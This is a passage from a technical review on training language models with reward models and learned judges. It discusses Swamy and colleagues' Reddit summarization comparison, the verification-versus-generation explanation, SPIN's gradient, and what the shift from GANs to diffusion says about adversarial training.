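In practice, training a reward model first worked better than training the policy directly on the preference data. Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using the same starting model, preference data and optimizer. In the reward-model version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and the ones that a frozen reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. This version's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of direct training, whether the models were trained on all of the preference data or only part of it.

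Almost tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from having more generated data. Using a narrower set of preference data didn't remove the advantage. The remaining explanation is that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule.

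If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, and the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. In another, the score was the word overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge cannot predict without information about that summary. The reward model gave no improvement in that test.

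The evidence comes from one kind of task and from frozen reward models, so it doesn't show that a co-trained judge would help in the same way. RARO's results loosely fit the pattern. With the smallest policy, its lead over other methods without a verifier was much larger on Countdown, where answers are easy to check, than on general mathematics.

Swamy and colleagues also identify a case where contrasting references with the policy's own outputs adds nothing. SPIN trains a model to prefer references over its own samples. In a simplified version that uses the policy's log-probability as the score, the samples' contribution to the gradient averages to zero, which leaves the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning. Training a judge on references is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the judge can learn something simpler than the policy must, such as how to recognize a wrong answer.

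### The weight of the historical evidence

The move from GANs to diffusion happened only once, and the training objective, the networks, the amount of computation and researchers' interests all changed within a few years. It is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training has a serious built-in flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers had a 90% chance of leaving GANs if the flaw exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because diffusion had other attractions. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to 60% after learning that researchers left. Other percentages would also give weak evidence, as long as diffusion's other attractions were substantial.

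The measurements made during the move to diffusion and likelihood models are better evidence about adversarial training than the move itself. BigGAN-deep's low recall and the failure of language GANs at every temperature show that adversarial training lost variety or quality in real systems. R3GAN shows that a better loss and network can remove much of this weakness in small image models. None of these results covers a pretrained language model that learns from a judge of quality, and a frozen judge, unlike a GAN's discriminator, doesn't change as the model trains.

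The history is most relevant to judges that learn only to tell reference answers from generated ones, because likelihood training can use the same references. Developers of such judges can apply Caccia and colleagues' test by fine-tuning the model on the references, sampling from it at several temperatures, and checking whether the adversarially trained policy produces better answers at the same level of variety.
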